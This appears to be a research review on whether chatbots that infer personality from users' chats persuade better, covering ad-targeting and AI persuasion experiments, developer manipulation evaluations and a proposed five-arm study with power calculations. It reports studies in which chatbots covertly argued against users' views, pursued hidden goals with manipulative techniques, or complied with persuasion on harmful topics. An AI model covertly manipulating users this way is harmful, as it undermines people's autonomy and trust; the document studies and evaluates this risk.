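None of these experiments tests the whole process, in which a chatbot infers a trait from ordinary chat and then changes its replies. In one, the researchers discussed politics with ChatGPT until it saved the topic to memory, and in the other, Zhong and colleagues wrote the memory files themselves. A fuller test would let a chatbot build its own notes from everyday requests, then ask it the same new questions many times with memory on and off.

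## How much inferred traits add to persuasion

A chatbot that infers someone's extraversion and adapts its replies is more persuasive only if the adapted message works better on that person than a standard one and the estimate is accurate enough to choose the right message. Researchers need experiments to test whether adapted messages work better, but they can calculate in advance how much a poor estimate would reduce the benefit.

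### Accuracy limits the gain

Suppose a campaign has two versions of a message. Version A is lively and works better on extraverts, while version B is quiet and works better on introverts. Let T be a person's extraversion, standardised so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The versions change the person's attitude by

A: m + bT

B: m − bT

where m is the average effect and b is how much one standard deviation of extraversion adds or subtracts. Choosing a version at random gives m on average. A sender who knows T uses A when T is above 0 and B when it is below, which gives m + b|T|. For a normal distribution, the average of |T| is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so perfect knowledge gains 0.80b.

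Now suppose the sender has only an estimate X, also standardised, that correlates with T at r. If the two follow a bivariate normal distribution, people with the estimate X have an average trait of rX. Choosing by the sign of X therefore gives m + br|X| on average. The average of |X| is again 0.80, so

gain from the estimate = r × 0.80b = r × gain from perfect knowledge

The table assumes that b is 1 percentage point. The correlations of 0.12 and 0.44 are GPT-4's averages in the chatbot experiment by Peters and colleagues.

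| Basis for choosing | r | Correct side of the average | Gain over random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session with a plain assistant | 0.12 | 54% | 0.10 points |
| One session with an assessing chatbot | 0.44 | 65% | 0.35 points |
| Perfect knowledge | 1 | 100% | 0.80 points |

At r = 0.44, 65% of guesses are correct, and they achieve 44% of the full gain. This is more than the 30% you get by subtracting the 35% of guesses that are wrong from the 65% that are correct, because most wrong guesses concern people near the average, for whom the choice of version hardly matters.

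The rule assumes that the effect is linear in the trait and that r is the correlation with the trait itself, not with a noisy questionnaire. If r is measured against a questionnaire whose errors are unrelated to the model's, the model's estimate retains a share of the gain from matching by questionnaire equal to r divided by the questionnaire's reliability. The BFI-2 has a reliability of 0.87, so this share is 51% at r = 0.44 and 14% at r = 0.12.

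The rule also assumes that the two versions are equally good on average, which is often wrong. If A is better overall, a sender without estimates would do best to use A for everyone, so the gain from matching should be measured against that. Suppose A is 1 point better on average and b is still 1. Perfect knowledge gains 0.40 points over always using A. An estimate with r = 0.44 gains 0.06 points, or 14% as much, and one with r = 0.12 gains practically nothing because it is rarely strong enough to justify switching to B.

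A language model can also write a separate message for each person. Suppose a message loses effect in proportion to the squared distance between its pitch and the person's trait, and the estimate X has a correlation of r with the trait, with both standardized. A generic message pitched at the average has an average squared distance of 1. Pitching at rX, which allows for the uncertainty in the estimate, reduces this to 1 − r². The gain is therefore r² of the gain from perfect knowledge, or 19% at r = 0.44 and 1.4% at r = 0.12. Pitching at X without this adjustment gives an average squared distance of 2 − 2r, which is worse than the generic message when r is below 0.5.

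All of this gives the gain as a share of what perfect knowledge would achieve. Only experiments can show how large that is.

### Facebook adverts matched to personality

The best-known experiments are the three advertising campaigns in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers used myPersonality data to find likes typical of people at each end of a trait. Liking "Stargate", for example, indicated introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" indicated extraversion. The researchers then advertised to people with those likes, so they targeted each person by a trait inferred from a single like.

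The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to 3.1 million women, and the second advertised a crossword app to 84,176 people. In both, each audience saw adverts written for people like them and adverts for the opposite type. The table shows how many of the people reached bought something or installed the app.

| Audience | Matched advert | Mismatched advert |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer, introverts | 121 of 762,197 | 62 of 762,218 |
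| Beauty retailer, extraverts | 117 of 814,308 | 90 of 791,270 |
| Crossword app, low openness | 174 of 18,210 | 37 of 8,926 |
| Crossword app, high openness | 140 of 29,277 | 149 of 27,763 |

Matching multiplied the odds of a purchase by 1.54 (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.90) and the odds of an installation by 1.31 (1.09 to 1.58). It multiplied the odds of a click on the crossword adverts by 1.38 (1.22 to 1.56) but had no effect on clicks for the beauty retailer.

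Comparing matched adverts with mismatched ones makes the benefit of matching look larger than comparing them with untargeted ones would. In the beauty campaign, matched adverts brought 15.1 purchases per 100,000 people reached and mismatched ones 9.8. Showing the two kinds at random would have brought about 12.4, so matching raised purchases by about 21% over that. The introverted adverts did better overall, and matching raised purchases by only about 11% over showing those to everyone. Even this smaller increase depends on the difference between 117 and 90 purchases among extraverts, which could be due to chance.

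In the crossword campaign, the low-openness advert had a higher installation rate than the high-openness advert in both audiences, though the difference was not significant among people high in openness. The advertiser would apparently have done at least as well by showing everyone the low-openness advert.

The third campaign advertised a puzzle game whose target audience was introverted on average. It compared the usual advert with one written for introverts, which multiplied the odds of installation by 1.15 (1.05 to 1.27). Everyone in the test belonged to the same audience, so the new advert might have appealed more to people of any personality, though Matz and colleagues report additional evidence that this does not explain the whole difference.

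### The dispute over ad delivery

Eckles and colleagues (2018) objected that Facebook's optimisation algorithms could have influenced the results. An advertiser chooses an audience, but the platform selects who within it sees each advert, favouring people predicted to respond. Braun and Schwartz (2021) call the resulting difference between the adverts' audiences "divergent delivery". Among the extraverts, for instance, the lively advert could have gone mostly to women who often buy cosmetics online, and the quiet one to women who seldom do. The lively advert would then have sold more even if its wording made no difference.

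*Reply to Eckles et al* agreed that such algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies, but called them an unlikely explanation for this pattern of results. Sharp and colleagues went further and suggested that the findings refute psychological targeting. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2018) rejected this claim in *Reply to Sharp et al*.

The matched crossword advert reached 18,210 people low in openness and the mismatched one only 8,926, which gives some reason to take the delivery problem seriously. Random assignment with equal budgets would have produced groups of about the same size, though the gap does not prove that the groups differed in other ways. Matz and colleagues controlled for age and gender in this campaign, but that cannot remove differences in shopping habits or interests.

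The problem also affects the testing tools that platforms offer advertisers. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) describes research that found divergent delivery in a real test with such tools. It advises advertisers to keep using them to predict which advert will perform best on the same platform with the same settings, but warns that the results may not show the effect of the advert itself. The same caution applies to the 2017 campaigns. They show that matched adverts sold more under Facebook's delivery system, but they are weaker evidence that matching changed what any given person did.

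### Messages written by language models

Later experiments avoided the delivery problem by assigning messages to participants directly. But they mostly measured what participants thought of a message, and they took participants' personality traits from a questionnaire instead of inferring them.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3 and ChatGPT to write adverts and political appeals for people with particular traits. The prompts were as simple as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". In one study, 471 people compared adverts written for opposite ends of a trait. Extraverts tended to prefer the advert written for extraverts, with a standardised coefficient of 0.29 (0.18 to 0.39). The coefficient was 0.20 for conscientiousness, 0.16 for openness and 0.00 for agreeableness. Telling participants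 that an AI had written the adverts, or that it had tailored them to personality, made no significant difference.

People can prefer one advert to another without either changing what they would do. In a stricter test, 320 people each saw only one iPhone advert, written for either introverts or extraverts. Matching the advert to the person's personality again raised its rating (0.25, interval 0.03 to 0.47), but the effect on how much people would pay was close to zero (0.04, interval −0.19 to 0.27).

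In the most realistic study, researchers invited back 297 people whose personality scores they already had. ChatGPT wrote each person an advert for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike trainers, both tailored to that person's most extreme trait. People who first saw the tailored Rome advert rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale, and would pay $117 more for the trip, than people who first saw a generic advert. The standardised effects were 0.31 (0.08 to 0.53) and 0.24 (0.01 to 0.47). Neither effect was significant for the trainers.

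No one in this study saw an advert tailored to somebody else, so some of the benefit may come from better writing rather than from matching adverts to readers' traits. The generic Rome advert printed in the paper ends in a string of hashtags, while the three tailored examples are livelier and have none. Even if matching accounted for the whole 0.43-point benefit, the rule for choosing between two versions implies that tailoring based on the assessing chatbot's estimates would add about 0.22 points, and tailoring based on the plain assistant's estimates about 0.06.

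The researchers had wanted to use complete personality profiles, but ChatGPT wrote a separate sentence for each trait. A current model would presumably combine the traits more smoothly.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tested whether people find political adverts more persuasive when the adverts match their level of openness. British participants each rated ten political adverts for persuasiveness on a five-point scale and answered the BFI-2's openness items. A language model had scored how much each advert should appeal to people high in openness. The researchers then calculated how much the ratings fell for each standard deviation of distance between the participant's openness and the advert's score.

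| Adverts | Participants | Change in rating | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Facebook adverts | 440 | −0.07 | −0.09 to −0.05 |
| Real Facebook adverts, repeated | 804 | −0.08 | −0.10 to −0.07 |
| Rewritten by GPT-3 | 803 | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
| Rewritten by ChatGPT | 804 | −0.03 | −0.04 to −0.02 |

These effects are tiny. With ChatGPT's adverts, even a mismatch of three standard deviations lowers the rating by less than a tenth of a point. The intervals are narrow, but each study used only ten adverts or ten pairs, and they don't fully reflect how much a different ten might have changed the result.

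Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects matter at scale. They estimate from a simulation that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade another 2,490 people in every 100,000. But they count people as persuaded if they rate the advert above the middle of the scale. These 2,490 people find an advert fairly persuasive, but nothing shows that they would change their minds or their votes. Simchon and colleagues defend such ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which the ratings correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. With a correlation of that size, people could often rate a message highly without changing their attitudes or intentions.

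The preference for matched adverts seems hard to remove. A follow-up with the same kind of adverts, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that it persisted even when people were warned about the targeting.

### Demographic and political information

Other experiments personalise messages with facts such as age, sex or party. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), a study of donation appeals, cites Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) among the studies that found no benefit from demographic personalisation. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in the second of its own two experiments but not in the first.

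In both experiments, appeals addressed to the wrong kind of person raised less than generic ones. Personalising a message from a false inference can therefore be worse than not personalising it. The guesses about sex in Zaman and Garimella's study were right for only half of the women, so messages based on them could easily put off more women than they won over.

Salvi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 debate people, with or without demographic data about its opponents. According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had this data. To isolate the data's effect, GPT-4 with the data must be compared with GPT-4 without it, and this difference can be uncertain even if only the informed version clearly beats humans. The experiment also supplied the data, so it did not test whether GPT-4 could infer it.

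*Sensed but Not Told* also cites large studies in which microtargeting added little to a strong generic prompt. Argyle (2025) found that persuasive AI messages changed attitudes, but found no evidence that customised messages did much more than a single generic one.

### Personalisation compared with other methods

The largest test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. This measures attitude change directly, unlike ratings of how persuasive a message seems.

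The researchers gave the models personal information in three ways:

- *In the prompt:* the model received the participant's initial attitude score and a written explanation of it.
- *In fine-tuning:* the model trained on earlier conversations labelled with the participants' attitudes, explanations and nine demographic and political facts.
- *In choosing replies:* a second model used all this information to predict which of several possible replies would persuade the person most.

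Averaged over the three methods, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points. The table compares it with other changes to the model or its instructions.

| Change | Added persuasion (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |

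No single method of personalisation added more than 1 point in any study. By comparison, using a model trained to predict persuasion to choose replies added 2.32 points for open-weight models, but much less for leading commercial ones. Two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart differed by 3.50 points.

The average condition in these experiments moved attitudes by 9.4 points, and personalisation accounted for about a twentieth of that. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 points (0.23 to 0.38). By that measure, personalisation added about as much as one or two extra claims.

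These models had accurate information because participants supplied it. If the proportional rule applied to inferred information, a correlation of 0.44 would reduce the gain from 0.43 points to 0.19, and a correlation of 0.12 would reduce it to 0.05. These estimates are rough because the models were not choosing between two fixed messages. The experiments did not include Big Five scores, so matching personality could have a larger benefit.

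Models instructed to use moral reframing, which means presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values, were significantly less persuasive than models given the basic instruction. This makes a large benefit less likely. Yet in the study by Matz, Teeny and colleagues, people tended to prefer climate appeals that matched their moral values. The two studies used different instructions and topics, but these results would be expected if matching a message to people's values affects how much they like it more than how much it persuades them.

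There is still little evidence on how much inferred traits add to persuasion, although the danger is widely discussed. Only one of the studies reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly used personalisation.

### Two experiments from 2026

Two striking recent experiments on AI persuasion do not isolate the effect of personalisation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems shifted attitudes by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did (3.1 to 6.1) and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did (4.3 to 7.5). In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised 14.7 pence more per person than the canvassers did (11.3 to 18.1).

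The AI systems had instructions to persuade with information, and the main comparisons varied who was persuading, not what the persuader knew about the other person. Another part of the experiment suggests that the AI's lead came from something other than knowledge of the user. When the AI had to write at a human's speed and length, which did not remove any of its information about the user, it averaged about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared (0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6).

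The researchers also tested whether the AI's advantage varied with 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics. After correction for multiple tests, only the person's initial attitude and their knowledge of the issue made a significant difference. This suggests that the AI's strategy works on most kinds of people without adjustment. But the AI used the same strategy with everyone, so the result does not show that traits are useless for choosing a message.

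After a median of ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks of ordinary chatbot use. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

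The covert chatbot had to know which side each person was on to argue against it, but no group had a chatbot that argued without this knowledge or with more of it. The experiment therefore did not measure what a personality profile would have added. It does show that a chatbot needs an opportunity to persuade. Few chatbot conversations are political, as Zu found, and a better profile does not make users bring up economic policy more often.

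### Answering objections without estimating a trait

A chatbot can adapt its arguments closely to someone without estimating anything about their personality. Suppose a woman opposes a congestion charge because she drives her mother to hospital twice a week. If the scheme exempts hospital journeys, the chatbot can tell her so, which answers her objection whether she is an introvert or an extravert. If she then says she doesn't trust the council to spend the money well, the chatbot can discuss the council's accounts, again without knowing anything about her personality.

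Trait matching instead means estimating what kind of person she is and choosing a tone or theme that tends to suit such people, possibly before she has said anything about the charge. The estimate may be wrong, and even a correct one does not include the fact that her mother is in hospital.

This distinction helps explain the small benefit of 0.43 points in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The models without personal information could still read and respond to what participants wrote during the conversation. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of having personal information in advance, not the benefit of responding to people's arguments.

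Conversation itself had a much larger effect. Talking to GPT-4o was 2.94 points (41%) more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points (52%). Part of the difference may come from answering objections, but conversations also last longer and have room for more claims. Argyle found little extra effect from interaction, so it is unclear how much responsiveness contributes.

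Making more claims may substitute for knowing the person. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest in the 2026 paper that more claims could raise the chance of including one the listener is receptive to, although their data can't separate this from other explanations. Suppose each claim independently has a 10% chance of persuading a given person, and a profile raises this to 12%. These percentages are invented, but the numbers of claims come from the experiment.

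| Claims in the conversation | Chance of at least one hit without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 72% | 78% |
| 37 | 98% | 99% |

The profile helps a persuader who has time for only a few arguments choose which to make, but a chatbot that can make 37 arguments has little need to know in advance which one will work.

Experiments on conspiracy theories also suggest that the content of the arguments matters. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), language models argued for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about, and could substantially raise or lower belief in it. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies, even though it did not change the information they had about the participants.

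## What persuasion evaluations need to measure

Several AI companies now test whether their models can manipulate people, and the European Union expects the largest developers to run such tests. In most of them, a chatbot argues with a stranger once, for a few minutes. Those tests don't cover cases where the chatbot already has information about the person from months of ordinary chat.

### How developers and public bodies treat persuasion

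OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is safe to release. The first version tracked persuasion as one of four risks, graded from "low" to "critical". OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025 after deciding that it did not fit the criteria in the updated *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under these criteria, a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

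An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Fortune (2025) thought the change was reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's argument unpersuasive.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, brings back persuasion under the name "harmful manipulation". It lists this as a systemic risk, with influence operations and election interference as examples. The framework sets three capability tiers for each of the other three risks (cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control) but none for manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Monitoring covers users the chatbot already has information about. But it has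 no control group, so it can't show whether an influence campaign it uncovers changed anyone's mind.

Google DeepMind does set a threshold, which it introduced in 2025 and still calls exploratory. Under the current wording, in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, to a degree that could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm.

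Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study that tested the model against this threshold with 610 British participants. Some talked to a chatbot that was told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use, while others read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers measured participants' opinions before and after, and whether they would sign a petition or donate. Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly more persuasive than its predecessor, and it did not reach the threshold. Google DeepMind has since released newer models, including Gemini 4 Argon, according to its *Model cards*.

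*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) extended this test to nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns about a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two food supplements. The model had a hidden goal, such as steering people towards the riskier fund. In one condition it was also instructed to use manipulative techniques. The paper doesn't describe giving the model a profile of the participant in either condition.

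With those instructions, 30.3% of the model's replies about public policy contained a manipulative technique, compared with 8.8% without them. Yet the two versions were often equally persuasive, so counting manipulative replies does not measure persuasion. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief, though this might be because the model used them on people who were already resisting.

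Other developers have published similar work. In a 2024 study, Anthropic asked people how much they agreed with a claim before and after they read an argument for it. The arguments were not tailored to particular readers. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities the company assessed, alongside weapons and cybersecurity. Outside researchers have also tested whether models will try to persuade at all. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade on clearly harmful topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. This test measured willingness, so its results don't conflict with Google DeepMind's finding that Gemini 3 Pro fell short of a threshold for ability.

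The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to assess four risks every time, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code's chairs and vice-chairs describe it as a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, and its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that signatories must develop scenarios of how each risk could arise in the real world. A company could write a scenario in which the chatbot has a year of someone's conversations, or one in which it has no history with the user, and these could require very different tests.

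The UK AI Security Institute comes closest to testing personalisation directly, through its researchers' part in the large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. In the 2025 experiments, participants supplied the personal information, so the models did not have to infer it. The 2026 comparison with debaters and canvassers did not vary what the AI knew about people.

### Strangers, simulated users and supplied profiles

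A model has little chance to learn what a stranger is like in one short session. After 15 messages with a plain assistant, GPT-4's personality estimates correlated with self-reports at only 0.12 on average. A conversation about two investment funds probably reveals no more. A commercial chatbot with memory may have hundreds of earlier messages to draw on, so a test with strangers can't measure how well it could use them to persuade.

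The same test can also exaggerate the danger. Participants have agreed to discuss the assigned topic until the end, whereas in ordinary chatbot use the topic has to come up on its own, as in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues.

Simulated users let evaluators run thousands of conversations cheaply and without exposing anyone to manipulation. In Google DeepMind's automated test, one chatbot played a person making a decision while Gemini 3 Pro talked to it. The company used the test only to count how often the model tried to manipulate, which is sensible because a simulated user has no opinion to change. Even that count may not carry over to real users. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative replies in simulated dialogues than in real ones, probably because simulated participants behave differently.

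A worse problem with simulated users is that they can make personalisation look more effective than it would be with real people. Their personalities are probably much easier to infer, judging by the model-written life stories in the study by Wigler and colleagues. The persuader and the simulated user have also learned similar stereotypes. If both associate introversion with a preference for quiet, factual messages, the persuader will write one and the simulated introvert will respond well, whether or not real introverts would. Matching messages to personality would then appear to work because both models share the stereotype.

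Supplied profiles, as in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, avoid this because the participants are real. But they skip the inference step, where a real system would make most of its mistakes, so the result is closer to an upper limit on the persuasive effect of that kind of information. They can also leave out the facts that matter most, such as the hospital visits in the congestion-charge example, which a chatbot might know about from an earlier request for directions.

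### A design with five arms

An experiment with five randomly assigned groups, or arms, could separate these possibilities. The design below is a proposal, not an established protocol.

Before the experiment, every participant takes the 60-item BFI-2 and agrees to share several weeks of their ordinary chatbot conversations. The researchers remove any conversation about the issue they plan to test, since a model could otherwise just look up the person's opinion. Some weeks later, each participant discusses that issue with a model that is trying to move them towards a randomly chosen side. They rate their agreement from 0 to 100 before the conversation, straight after it and again some months later. The model, the basic instructions and the length of the conversation are the same for everyone. Only the information about the participant differs:

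- *No profile:* the model knows only what the participant writes in this conversation.
- *Questionnaire profile:* the model receives the participant's five BFI-2 scores.
- *Inferred profile:* the model receives five scores in the same format, which it has estimated from the participant's earlier conversations.
- *Another person's profile:* the model receives the questionnaire scores of a random other participant, presented as this participant's own.
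- *Free adaptation:* the model receives the earlier conversations themselves and may use anything in them.

In every arm, the model can respond to objections as they come up, so the differences between arms measure only the value of knowing something in advance.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire profile and no profile | The gain from good information about traits |
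| Inferred profile and no profile | The gain from traits the model has worked out itself |
| Questionnaire profile and inferred profile | What errors of inference cost |
| Questionnaire profile and another person's profile | Whether the profile has to belong to the right person |
| Another person's profile and no profile | The effect of having a profile at all, even a wrong one |
| Free adaptation and inferred profile | The value of what five scores leave out |

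The evaluation includes the arm with another person's profile because a profile might improve a message even if it doesn't match the reader. A model may write more vividly when it has a character to write for, as may have happened with the tailored Rome advert in the study by Matz, Teeny and colleagues.

A test arm with the wrong profile can't replace the arm with no profile, because a wrong profile may make a message less persuasive than a generic one. Under the squared-distance assumption used earlier, the average squared distance is 0 for a message that fits the reader exactly, 1 for a generic message and 2 for a message written for a random other person. Comparing the right profile with a wrong one would therefore make personalisation look twice as valuable as comparing it with no profile.

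The free-adaptation condition helps show which safeguards would work. If it moved attitudes by 2 points more than the no-profile condition, while the inferred profile made no difference, the danger would come from remembered facts about people's lives. Limiting a chatbot's access to old conversations would then reduce the danger, but stopping it from estimating personality would not.

Published experiments have already used parts of this design. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* compared donation appeals that were matched to the recipient, mismatched or not tailored at all. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with and without information about the participant, and Velez and colleagues studied persuasion during weeks of ordinary chatbot use. None of these experiments had a model infer someone's traits from earlier conversations and then use them to persuade the same person.

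### Why accuracy needs its own figure

Suppose two companies run this experiment, and both find that the inferred profile adds nothing. To interpret the two results, we need to know how well each model's estimates correlate with self-report. At the first company, the correlation is 0.05. The model failed to infer the traits, so a later model that succeeds might produce a different result. At the second, the correlation is 0.50, and even the questionnaire profile adds nothing. That model inferred the traits fairly well, but they were of no use, a finding more likely to hold for later models.

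Under the earlier rule for choosing between two versions of a message, an inferred profile with r = 0.44 should keep about half of the questionnaire profile's gain, a prediction that evaluations can test. A much larger gain would probably mean that the estimates contain useful information missing from self-reports, while a much smaller one may mean that the model isn't using its own estimates.

Evaluators can test whether the persuader model uses the profile it is given. In the arm where it receives another person's profile, they could show a second model the persuader's messages, that profile and the profile of a random third person, then ask which profile the persuader had. If the second model is right only half the time, the profile probably had little effect on the messages, and it would be unsurprising if it didn't make them more persuasive. Another person's profile gives a cleaner check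 than the participant's own, because the persuader cannot have picked up those traits from the participant's replies.

Accuracy is also far easier to measure than persuasion. With 1,000 people, a correlation of 0.44 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.39 to 0.49. Once a company has these people's questionnaire scores and permission to keep their conversations, it can test every new model on the same data without trying to persuade anyone.

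### How many people the experiment needs

Attitudes vary a lot between people, so small differences between arms are hard to detect. Let σ be the standard deviation of the attitude scores and n the number of people in each arm. The standard error of the difference between two arms is then

σ × √(2/n)

To be significant at the usual 5% level, an observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of getting such a result, the true difference δ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting δ = 2.80 × σ × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

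n = 2 × 2.80² × σ² / δ²

With a standard deviation of 25 points, this is about 9,800/δ², so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. The last two rows of the table use the 0.43 points that personalisation added in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and the earlier rough estimate of 0.19 points for inferred information.

| Difference to detect | People per arm | Five arms |
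|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2,450 | 12,250 |
| 1 point | 9,800 | 49,000 |
| 0.43 points | 53,000 | 265,000 |
| 0.19 points | 271,000 | 1.4 million |

These figures are for a single comparison. If the researchers plan four comparisons and correct for this by requiring p < 0.0125 in each, the 9,800 rises to about 13,900.

Adjusting for people's attitudes before the conversation can reduce the required sample by much more than that. It multiplies the sample size by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between attitudes before and after. If the 25 points are the spread of the raw scores and ρ is 0.8, each arm needs about 3,500 people instead of 9,800 to detect a 1-point effect. If 25 points is the spread after adjustment, the 9,800 figure already includes this reduction, so evaluators should estimate both the raw spread and ρ in a pilot study.

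Persuasion evaluations should also report changes of view on the full scale. Akbulut and colleagues counted how many people became more convinced of their view and how many switched sides. The second count includes someone who moves from 49 to 51 but not someone who moves from 5 to 45. Such counts are easy to understand, but they discard information needed to detect a 1-point difference.

Existing tests, some built for other purposes, are too small to detect such differences. Google DeepMind had 421 people talk to a chatbot. If they were split evenly between the two Gemini models, and attitudes had a standard deviation of 25 points, the comparison would miss a true difference of less than about 5 points more than half the time. A finding of "no significant difference" between the models is therefore weak evidence that they are equally persuasive.

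Recruitment may be harder than the analysis. The two largest collections of complete or near-complete ChatGPT histories described so far came from 1,057 and 668 people, and this design needs tens of thousands of donors. Researchers would also have to repeat at least part of the study in other countries, because 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries in the tests by Akbulut and colleagues showed a significant difference. Companies that run chatbots already have enough users, so they are in the best position to run the study, with users' consent and a full explanation afterwards. Outside researchers would need access to the data to check the results.

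### Whether the test is worth its cost

There is a good case for spending the money instead on causes of persuasion already known to have large effects, such as the number of factual claims a model makes, and treating personalisation as a detail. In the 2025 experiments, personalisation added 0.43 points, while telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.29. The 49,000 people needed to look for a 1-point effect in five arms would fill 20 arms of 2,450, enough to compare a range of models, instructions and training methods for differences of 2 points.

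This view is right for the tests a company runs before every release. A small test of personalisation would nearly always find no effect, and the company might then cite that result as evidence of safety.

The average effect of 0.43 points is a weaker reason never to test personalisation, because it came from supplied information and a single conversation. No one has measured what a model can do with months of someone's chats. Akbulut and colleagues note that studies of personalisation conflict, perhaps partly because researchers define it differently, and they leave highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people to future work. A large effect on a small group could also produce an average near zero. If personalisation moved 2% of people by 20 points and nobody else, the average would rise by only 0.4 points.

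The experiment would cost less if it were run in two stages, and only when something relevant changes, such as a chatbot's memory. The first stage would have three arms: no profile, questionnaire profile and free adaptation. With 9,800 people per arm, or 29,400 in total, each difference between arms would have a margin of error of about 0.7 points. If the questionnaire profile adds nothing, an inferred version of the same five scores is unlikely to add much, and the researchers can skip the other two arms. If it does add something, the second stage can show how much of the gain remains when the model has to infer the traits itself. That stage would need more people per arm because it would measure only part of an already small effect.
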